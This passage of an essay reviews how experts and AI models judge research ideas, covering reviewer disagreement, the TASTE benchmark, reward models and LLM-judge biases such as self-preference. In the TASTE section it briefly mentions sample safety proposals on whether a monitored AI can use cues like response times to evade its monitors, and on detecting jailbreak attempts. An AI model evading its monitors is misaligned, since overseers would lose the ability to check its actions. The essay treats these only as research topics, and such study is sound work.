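Hiding who made a work is still a good idea. Boden mentions critics who admired a picture and changed their minds after learning that a machine had made it. Colton, Cook and colleagues, in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, argue that researchers have made this prejudice worse by staging contests between people and software. A panel can rate unlabelled works for quality without having to guess who made them.

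### Grant reviewers and novelty

Experts may also share a dislike of unfamiliar ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) looked for this in a real competition at an American medical school. The competition offered $2,500 prizes for the 12 best ideas for research on endocrine disease and attracted 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, only some of whom worked on the disease, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The scientists scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores in total. They didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

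A librarian gave each proposal keywords from a standard medical list. The researchers then measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in about 21 million published articles. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so 33 new pairs would be half the total.

Among the more conventional proposals, scores rose with novelty, but the most novel proposals scored lower. Scientists also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, an effect worth 1.1 points out of 10. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the effect of novelty was about as large. They suggest that specialists notice more faults, and that everyone tends to misread ideas from outside the established way of thinking. If so, averaging more opinions wouldn't solve the problem.

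*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, had "bias" in its title. The evidence for bias is weaker than the evidence that very novel proposals got low scores. Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty, and they accept that very novel proposals may have worse prospects. A proposal could also have many new keyword pairs because its author had combined things that don't belong together. To show that the reviewers were wrong, someone would have to know how the rejected projects would have turned out.

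### Thousands of scientists rate machine ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran a far larger survey, using ideas from AI systems. They started with 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, its background and the authors' own hypotheses. One puzzle was why borrowers repay more reliably when a whole group is liable for each member's loan. The human hypothesis was that members watch and pressure each other.

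The researchers gave 26 language models the puzzle and background, but not the human hypothesis, and asked for new hypotheses. They then sent each paper's author five of these, chosen to be as different as possible. The author rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt it. The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part. The analysis used 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of those participants.

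Only 6% of the invited scientists took part, but they closely resembled the rest in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI. They may still have differed in their attitudes to AI, which nobody measured.

The survey departs from Amabile's rules in two ways. The scientists received definitions of the criteria and had to pass a test on them. Usually only one scientist rated each idea, so nobody can check whether a second would have agreed.

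Probability mattered most to the scientists. When a scientist rated one of two otherwise similar ideas a point higher for probability, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher on average. The difference was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Biologists and medical researchers put slightly more weight on probability than social scientists did, perhaps because failed experiments cost them more.

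The scientists also preferred ideas like their own. Bao and colleagues used software to measure how closely each idea resembled the author's hypothesis, on a scale with a maximum of 1. An idea that was 0.2 closer got ratings about 0.7 points higher for probability, 0.5 higher for feasibility and 0.6 lower for novelty. The scientists also rated their willingness to adopt it about 0.26 points higher than those ratings would explain.

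Neither preference has to be a mistake. The authors had usually just written a paper about their own hypothesis and may have had good evidence for it, so a similar idea may have been more likely to be true. They may also have had the right equipment to test it. Someone deciding how to spend the next two years can reasonably prefer an experiment that will probably work. These preferences become a problem when a funder treats willingness to adopt an idea as a measure of its value to everyone else.

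The medical reviewers, by contrast, gave lower scores to work close to their own field. Boudreau and colleagues asked reviewers to score other people's proposals, while Bao and colleagues asked scientists what they would take up themselves. A specialist might pursue an idea close to her own and still find more faults in a rival's proposal. So anyone choosing a panel can expect the experts' closeness to the work to affect their judgments, but can't assume in which direction.

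Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, especially in social science, though they didn't rate the ideas as less novel, feasible or probable. They may dislike taking ideas from machines in particular, or from anyone. The survey doesn't show which is true, because nobody rated ideas from other people.

### Ideas that nobody proposed

A panel rates only the ideas it is given, so its ratings can miss kinds of ideas that models rarely propose. Bao and colleagues found such a gap by comparing models' ideas with the human authors' hypotheses. Every model was less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, which is a claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Models that reason at length before answering produced a wider range of ideas than those that don't, but they shared this weakness.

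The prompt may be part of the cause, because it asked for "publishable" hypotheses and journals tend to avoid null results. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Bao and colleagues then examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that reported no null findings had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They blame language models for the rise, though the timing alone can't establish that. They also simulated a field in which greater use of AI suppresses null results, and the field's knowledge got worse. They assumed the suppression, so the result isn't further evidence that it happens.

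### A model trained on the scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues used the ratings to train a reward model, which is a model that learns from judgements to predict a score. They turned the ratings into pairs, each recording which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher, and trained a language model called Qwen3-14B to give every idea a score r. The training assumed that the chance of a scientist preferring idea a to idea b depends on the difference between their scores:

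P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. In some versions, the training also pushed two scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart. The model's input included the scientist's own hypothesis so it could learn to judge from the scientist's point of view.

The table shows how often different judges agreed with scientists about pairs of ideas that the reward model had not seen in training. Guessing would score 50%.

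| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork, the best existing reward model tested | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two ideas | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The result in the fourth row is worse than guessing partly because the judge often gave both ideas about the same score, which the scientist never did. Asking the judge to choose between the ideas removed most of the problem. On that comparison, the trained models' advantage was 3 to 8 percentage points. But swapping the order of the ideas or rewording the question often changed o4-mini's answers, so its results are less dependable than they look.

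To estimate how well people would do, Bao and colleagues took pairs of papers submitted to the same conference and found that when one reviewer preferred one paper in a pair, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. The reward models beat this figure, but that doesn't show they are better judges than scientists, because the conference reviewers were scoring whole papers, mostly in computer science, and nobody measured how often two biologists would agree about these hypotheses.

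The model may also have got many pairs right just by measuring how closely each idea resembled the scientist's own hypothesis, which it was given. Scientists tended to rate ideas like their own as less novel and more probable. Bao and colleagues tested several simple measures of novelty, which did little better than guessing, but those measures compared each idea with the background text, not with the scientist's hypothesis. Adding a comparison with the hypothesis would show how much else the model had learned about scientists' taste.

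### When the maker knows more than the judges

Amabile's technique requires judges who understand the work at least as well as its maker. This condition is easy to miss because her studies always met it. Artists judged children's collages, and published poets judged haiku that students had ten minutes to write.

Judges don't have to be able to do the work themselves. The psychologist David Perkins observed that most people are better at critiquing work than producing it, which is why someone who couldn't write a good novel can still recognize one. But judges do need to understand the work. Kaufman and colleagues think it would make little sense to ask the public about a new theory in nuclear engineering. To find judges who would understand the ideas, Bao and colleagues sent each puzzle to a scientist who had written a paper about it, though even that scientist might not understand an idea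 that draws on a distant field.

Suppose the AI system that proposed the chess experiment understands language models better than any of the ten people reviewing its proposal. The reviewers are in the same position as the 106 students. They may agree closely with each other and still rank the proposals quite differently from someone who understands them better. Kaufman and colleagues could discover the students' mistake by asking ten poets, but the reviewers of the chess experiment would have no better-informed panel to consult.

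## What to do when experts disagree

When one reviewer gives the chess proposal 8 and another gives it 3, the right response depends on why they disagree.

One of the experts may have made a mistake. Perhaps the sceptic missed a paragraph about tests in cooking and law, and thought the researchers would test the model only on chess. Someone can show him the paragraph so that he can correct his score.

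They may instead expect different results. The enthusiast thinks there is a 50% chance that a habit of admitting mistakes would spread from chess to other subjects, and the sceptic puts it at 5%. A small pilot experiment might help, but rereading the proposal won't.

Two experts may also disagree because they have different values. One may care most about untried ideas and the other about results that will hold up. Correcting errors or gathering more evidence would not settle this. The panel should report the split and the reasons for it, and leave the decision to whoever sets the funder's priorities.

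Using the wrong remedy causes problems. Averaging the scores gives 5.5, which is far too low if the sceptic missed a paragraph. A panel that treats a difference in values as a mistake will press the minority to give in. Mistakes will also go uncorrected if the panel politely accepts them as differences in values.

### What an agreement rate can't show

Suppose many experts say which of two proposals is better, and any two experts agree 68% of the time. One explanation is that one proposal really is better and each expert independently recognizes it 80% of the time. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

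0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Another explanation is that 80% of experts want one kind of research and 20% want another, and nobody has made a mistake. The chance that two randomly chosen experts want the same kind is also 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

| | Independent mistakes | Different tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 68% | 68% |
| A majority of 11 experts picks the favourite | 99% | 99% |
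| Experts who would still object if they knew everything | 0% | 20% |
| An expert gives the same answer when asked again | 68% | 100% |

Averaging experts' judgments removes error only when they disagree because some of them are mistaken. A panel of 11 is then nearly always right, even if each member is wrong a fifth of the time. If a fifth of experts instead disagree because they want something different, a larger panel gives a better estimate of that share but doesn't reduce it.

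Asking the experts again a month later would help distinguish careless slips from differences in taste, provided they had forgotten their first answers. Slips would vary from one occasion to the next, while tastes would mostly stay the same. But asking again may not distinguish tastes from false beliefs, because an expert who doesn't know about an important earlier paper will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

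A conditional question can show whether experts disagree about facts or values. A funder could ask both reviewers how they would score the chess proposal if they knew the effect would spread to other subjects. If the sceptic's score rises from 3 to 8, the disagreement was about facts. If it stays at 3, he wants the money to achieve something else.

### Two committees, same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers independently. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were accepted by both, so a different committee would have replaced about half the accepted papers.

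*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021. The committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced 35% disagreement, so Cohen's kappa was only about 0.34. Again, about half the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

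Agreement was even worse on which papers were best, which is a problem for anyone who has to choose ten proposals to fund out of a thousand. Across all the pairs, one committee recommended 29 papers for talks or other special attention, the other recommended 25, and they agreed on 3.

The organizers later showed the chairs of the split papers what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some splits clearly involved mistakes, such as a committee overlooking an incorrect proof. In others, expert reviewers disagreed about how valuable the work was. The 7% may understate the share of mistakes, because people don't like to admit them.

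Mistakes seem to explain only part of why experts disagree. In a related survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. They are unlikely to have misread their own papers that often, so different expectations or values probably explain much of the disagreement.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a score is a matter of opinion. They modelled each score as

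score = quality of the paper + reviewer's general generosity + reviewer's particular view of this paper

After removing generosity, they found that the other two terms contributed almost equally to the variation in scores. They call the last term subjective, but it contains everything reviewers don't share in their judgments of a paper, including both misreadings and differences in taste, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the 68%.

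Consistency is a poor goal on its own, because two review committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly and choose badly. If committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for those mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time.

When only one committee in the 2021 experiment recommended a paper, the organizers accepted it unless the other had found a fatal flaw. This seems a sensible way to combine the remedies, because one committee's enthusiasm outweighs the other's indifference, but a serious error counts against a paper no matter who finds it.

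### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research fellowship, tests whether AI models have research taste, meaning skill in choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The test uses human preferences about proposals for AI safety research as its standard, so the researchers first had to find preferences that experts shared.

The team started with 93 proposals by human researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted them, and the team added more questions. The model then wrote many proposals for each question, and a series of filters reduced these to three for each of 45 questions, or 135 in total. One proposed testing whether an AI system that has worked under monitoring can use clues such as response times to get around the monitors.

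Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores.

Amabile's technique forbids discussion because a persuasive judge can sway the others. Baig and colleagues allowed discussion within pairs, but compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not joined that discussion. If partners had only persuaded each other, their new preferences should have been no closer to the other pair's than before.

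| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%, but this compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly held ones afterwards. Across all preferences, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among strongly held preferences it rose by 9 points, but the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points either way. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than averaging would have, but that figure comes from only 44 comparisons. The evidence for keeping only confident judgements made after discussion is therefore better than the evidence for discussion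 itself.

For the final test, they kept proposal pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They included pairs written for different questions, which gave them many more to choose from. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Scores from the researchers in the other discussion pair supported the chosen answer 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 proposal pairs where one of those researchers had scored both proposals.

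### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of the table below adds the remedy that seems to suit each cause.

| Main cause | Share | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Correction |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Correction |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Correction |
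| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| They had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work | 23% | Evidence |
| They gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Reporting the split |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

About a third of the disagreements were mistakes or confusion that someone could have cleared up in a few minutes. Settling another quarter or so would have taken evidence that the researchers couldn't get in a meeting. In a fifth, the researchers wanted different things. For example, one researcher favoured a proposal to check whether attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules leave detectable traces, because it was a simple and necessary first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty, and both kept their rankings even though they understood each other.

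The exact shares are uncertain because a model both devised the categories and did the sorting. People also don't always give their real reasons. For example, a researcher who finds a technique boring may say it won't work.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the models means little. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The newest models in the test date from July 2026, and later ones may do better.

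Some errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed one model's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even after the researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders.

The models also gave too much weight to the question behind each proposal. Like the human researchers, they were instructed to judge the idea and not how well it answered the question. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well they answered it. Fable 5 got 69% of pairs right when the proposals answered different questions and 31% when they answered the same one. Hiding the question raised its accuracy on same-question pairs to 47%. Five leading models gained 17 points on average, though the test contained only 18 such pairs.

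The models also seem to have weighed the criteria differently from the researchers. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the models' answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51). But the models' own choices depended strongly on importance and very little on novelty, and their judgements of importance were almost unrelated to the researchers' preferences.

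The 77% is a little misleading as a target for models, because it measures how often fallible people agree. If each pair has one right answer, and two equally accurate researchers agree 77% of the time, each of them is right about 87% of the time. A model that was always right would then match only about 87% of the labels. The comparison also shows only that these models, each working alone, did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner.

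### What the filter removes

Baig and colleagues looked for cases where people agree, because disagreement makes it unclear what a model's answer should be compared with. This is reasonable, but it limits what the test can measure, since filtering out misreadings also removes many disagreements about facts and values. The test is least likely to contain cases like the chess proposal, with its scores of 8 and 3, where a funder most needs help. The proposals may also be unusually conventional, because the team selected drafts that resembled human-written ones. It thought this improved their quality but made them less novel.

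Some contested cases remained. Each label is one researcher's opinion, and on 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparisons with the other researchers' scores went against it. One person supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and three people supplied 79. A model that shared those three people's preferences would do well whether or not their taste was good.

For 24 more questions, Baig and colleagues collected ratings from only four of the researchers. They left these ratings out because agreement was much lower, which they took as a sign of lower quality. They may be right, but real differences in values would lower agreement just as carelessness would.

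Critics have objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, or ten minutes per proposal. In an earlier trial, the team entered two machine-written proposals in a real selection meeting, where one came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that a machine had written them, which the team attributes partly to the ability of the models and partly to the limits of a hurried review.

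Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the test is small, that its pairs overlap, and that ten researchers from two organizations may not represent the field. They also note that some raters judged proposals outside their specialties, and recommend that future raters stick to narrower areas of expertise. This should help with the disagreements about whether a technique will work.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

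Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to reduce disagreement by asking whether a particular objection is good rather than whether a conclusion is right. They focused on subjects such as ethics and the nature of consciousness, which have no answer key and no accepted method for finding one. People who disagree about the conclusion may still agree about the quality of an objection.

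One example is an argument that tries to derive a moral claim from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what she believes. Another objection is that the second premise brings in the moral claim, since her moral beliefs can't all be true unless people ought to do what she thinks they ought to do. This objection scored 0.95, 1 and 1. Raters can see that the second objection is better without settling any question in ethics.

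To test the ratings, four people independently rated 52 objections, and two others rated some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each person's average distance from the final group average was between 0.08 and 0.13. Afterwards it was between 0.06 and 0.07. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one objection even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it.

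Many of the early disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail an objection needed. Only three large disagreements remained. In the first, the raters still found each other's readings implausible. In the second, they disagreed about how convincing an imaginary example was, and in the third, about whether the original argument had already taken the objection into account.

Much of the improvement came from extra time rather than from discussion. The main rater, Emery Cooper, rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's. This alone cut the average distance between her ratings and the final ones from 0.123 to 0.077. Her own scores were part of the final average, so these figures may make her ratings look more accurate than they were, but they support the critics who wanted TASTE's researchers to have more time.

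Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset contained 1,461 objections and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the human ratings are noisy. The best models still scored well below that.

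Opus 5 had the highest score on the broader index, which gives this dataset a weight of 60%. But in TASTE's main test, Opus 5 did no better than guessing. This may be because the flaws in an argument are often visible in the text, whereas the merits of a research proposal depend more on forecasts and priorities.

Rating arguments still involves some value judgements. Cooper and colleagues found that their own intuitions affected some ratings, and acknowledge that different raters might have agreed less. People can also mean different things by a good argument. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists datasets whose raters judged clarity, effectiveness, civility or emotional appeal. A rude but valid objection would do well by some of these standards and badly by others.

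### Hume's critics

If experts still disagree after correcting their mistakes, a funder might look for better experts. The philosopher David Hume defended this approach in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. He thought good critics need sound sense, fine perception, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice, and that their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

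Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. The onlookers laugh at both, until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. The men had seemed to disagree, but each had noticed something real that everyone else had missed.

The opposite view is that taste has no common standard, because beauty exists only in the mind of the person looking and nobody can be mistaken about it. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave sceptics a further argument in 1979, when he linked people's tastes to their class and education. Critics who went to the same schools may agree only because they learned the same preferences.

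Hume replied that nobody really believes all judgements are equal, since anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton would seem ridiculous. This is persuasive for large differences, and the results in TASTE are consistent with it. On pairs of proposals written for different questions, agreement among confident researchers rose from 64% to 79% when only gaps of at least two points counted. But the sceptic can say that shared training would produce the same pattern.

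Hume's approach also has a practical problem. The key found in the barrel showed that the wine tasters were good judges, but a funder choosing reviewers has no similar fact to check their judgments against. She can test some of the qualities on Hume's list, for example by planting an error in a proposal to see who notices it, but she can't test in the same way whether a reviewer gives novelty the right weight.

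Hume allowed for disagreements in which nobody is at fault. He wrote that a man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, so he would not expect even perfect critics to agree about everything. His standard suits the parts of a judgement that depend on skill, such as understanding a proposal, knowing the literature and predicting results. The sceptic has a better case when reviewers have the same understanding, knowledge and predictions but different priorities.

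### Keeping the disagreement

A funder who can't remove a disagreement can keep it in the result. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a method for this called jury learning. They train a model on ratings labelled with who gave them, so that it learns to predict how each person would rate something new. The user then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the program repeatedly draws people who fit that make-up from the data, predicts their ratings and reports a typical verdict.

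The researchers designed jury learning for detecting abusive comments, a task on which groups often disagree. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. For the chess proposal, a funder could compare a jury of engineers with a jury of theorists. An ordinary average also gives some people more influence, depending on who happened to supply the ratings, but jury learning makes that choice explicit.

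But the jurors' ratings are only predictions, and good predictions need many ratings from each person. In TASTE's main test, models predicted a particular researcher's preferences. Fable 5 got 60% right and did no worse when it gave its own opinion instead. Opus 5 got 51% right when predicting the researcher's preferences and 62% when giving its own opinion. When the models also saw examples of researchers' past ratings, they often relied on crude clues, such as which techniques a researcher liked.

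Another method predicts a range of scores. An ordinary reward model gives each output one number, so it can't distinguish a proposal that everyone rates 6 from one that half the experts rate 9 and half rate 3. Distributional preference learning, which Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2023, estimates the spread of the scores as well as their average. In one version, the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers a to b is

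P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

Here μ is an output's average score, σ measures the spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A funder hoping for a few great successes might choose the proposal with the 9s and 3s, while one who needs to avoid failure might choose the one with the 6s.

The researchers tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers, where some people judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. A wide spread of scores helped reveal requests where those aims conflicted. Choosing answers by the low end of the range, instead of the average, made the model less likely to favour harmful ones.

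A wide spread of ratings doesn't show why experts disagree. If the training data contains only anonymous comparisons, an 80 to 20 split caused by mistakes looks the same as one caused by different tastes. Jury learning records who gave each rating, so it can detect when the same people are always on the same side. But that doesn't show whether those people are prejudiced or just want something different.

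When reviewers disagree, the funder needs their reasons. A useful report on the chess proposal might say that six of ten reviewers would fund it, three expect the effect to be limited to chess, and one would rather spend the money on repeating earlier experiments. A pilot experiment could change the minds of the three.

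## Automated judges and models trained on human taste

A panel can spend an hour on the chess proposal, but not on each of a thousand machine-written ones. A funder with that many proposals has two cheaper options. She can ask a language model, called an LLM judge, which are best, or she can train a reward model to predict choices people have already made, such as which papers reviewers preferred. An LLM judge doesn't need these data, but nobody chose its standards, whereas a reward model's standards come from whichever choices its developers collected.

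Many reward models convert the difference between two scores into a predicted preference, using the same formula as the model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings. Suppose three proposals score 2.0, 0.6 and −0.8. The first leads the second by 1.4 points, and the second leads the third by the same amount, so the formula predicts that 80% of judges would prefer the higher-scoring proposal in each pair. The first leads the third by 2.8 points, which gives 94%. The 94% prediction makes sense if the judges share a standard and sometimes make mistakes. But if 80% of them want one kind of research and 20% want the opposite, only 80% will prefer the first to the third, so the prediction of 94% is too high.

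### Text statistics and readers

Some researchers avoid judges and calculate creativity from the text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text is made of word sequences absent from a large sample of the web. Other measures count repeated grammatical patterns.

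Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested these measures and an LLM judge on creative and uncreative sets of three kinds of work. The creative sets were story plots by people, unconventional solutions to practical problems, and accepted conference papers. The uncreative sets were plots by language models, conventional solutions, and rejected papers whose scores for soundness and presentation were similar to those of the accepted papers. Each cell gives the average for the creative set, then the uncreative one.

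| Measure | Story plots | Practical problems | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.0 / 7.4 | 14.0 / 14.1 | 8.6 / 8.5 |
| Grammatical repetition (lower means more varied) | 5.47 / 6.03 | 6.16 / 6.15 | 5.68 / 5.66 |
| LLM judge | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

None of the measures separated the accepted papers from the rejected ones. The Creativity Index did well at telling creative plots from "uncreative" ones, but the latter were all machine-written, so it may have been detecting machine prose.

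Reader ratings support this suspicion. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories from an internet writing forum and 100 from five language models. They asked 115 people to rate stories on 11 qualities, including originality, surprise and overall creativity, without telling them who had written the stories. The readers rated the two sets of stories about equally creative. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with their creativity ratings, and most of the correlations between the seven statistics and the 11 qualities were between −0.2 and 0.2. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between grammatical repetition and how detailed a story seemed.

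Each story had only about two ratings, and noisy ratings lower correlations. But even if only a quarter of the variation in the averaged ratings reflected real differences between stories, correcting for the noise would only raise the correlation from 0.07 to 0.14. Translation is a bigger problem. Nearly all the readers were native Italian speakers, and a language model produced the Italian versions of the human stories. Anyone who read those versions was judging the author's plot in the model's prose, which may have made the two groups seem more alike.

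### What LLM judges prefer

Tutone and colleagues also had Llama 3.3, an older model, rate the stories on the same five-point scale:

| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

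The paper concludes that the judge was strongly biased towards machine-written stories. The bias is clear for novelty, where the gap between the judge's scores for the two groups of stories was almost five times the readers' gap. For creativity, the two gaps were about the same size, although the judge's scores were so close to the maximum that they left little room for a larger gap. The judge gave every machine story 5 out of 5 for creativity, so nobody could use those scores to choose the best one.

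Its scores for the human stories also agreed poorly with the readers' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The stories it rated as creative were mostly the ones it also rated as detailed.

Tutone and colleagues describe the bias as self-preference, although Llama 3.3 hadn't written any of the stories. Self-preference is hard to establish because a judge may favour its own answers when they are better, and a weak judge may choose a wrong answer because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a baseline, which is how often the judge prefers a wrong answer from a similar model. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one 40% of the time, and a similar model's wrong answer 35% of the time, only the extra 5 percentage points count as self-preference. This works for mathematics, where answers can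 be certified as wrong, but not for poems or research plans, where they can't.

Judges can also favour models related to their own, according to research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) lists sensitivity to answer order and a bias towards longer answers. Length is hard to correct for because a proposal's extra length may come from a necessary control experiment.

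The wording of the question matters too, as it did for judgements of novelty. When Lu and colleagues asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20% of the judge's verdicts contradicted each other. On research papers, the judge's scores for contribution correlated at only 0.16 with the reviewers' scores. Because the reviewers were themselves inconsistent, even an ideal judge's correlation would have been well below 1, but probably above 0.16. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

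Judges can do well on narrower questions. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026), a judge ranked 30 solutions to practical problems by novelty, and its ranking correlated at 0.80 with the majority view of human judges. That result would not justify using the same judge to decide which solutions work. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which novelty ratings of research methods had a correlation of −0.06 with how well the methods performed, though the ratings may have measured novelty accurately. An evaluator has to check a judge against people separately for each quality it is supposed to measure.

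### Approving unsound proposals

Soundness should be easier to judge than creativity, because a missing control group is a fault whatever the funder's taste. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can spot unsound experiments before anyone runs them. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, and kept papers whose reviewers agreed closely on a high or low score for soundness. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound by the reviewers' scores.

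Twelve models judged each proposal. With a standard prompt, they approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones on average. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, these rates fell to 19.9% and 36.2%. GPT-5.4, the best judge with the standard prompt, rejected all 1,099 proposals with the stricter one.

The reviewers had read whole papers, so a disappointing result may have lowered their opinion of a reasonable plan. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given, with one researcher per proposal. With the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

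We can also calculate from the published percentages how often the researchers agreed with the original reviewers, so we can compare people and models on the same 327 proposals. The last column is for a hypothetical funder with 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are sound.

| Judge | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, standard prompt | 65% | 84% | 12% |
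| Models, severe prompt | 16% | 27% | 16% |
| One human researcher | 8% | 58% | 44% |

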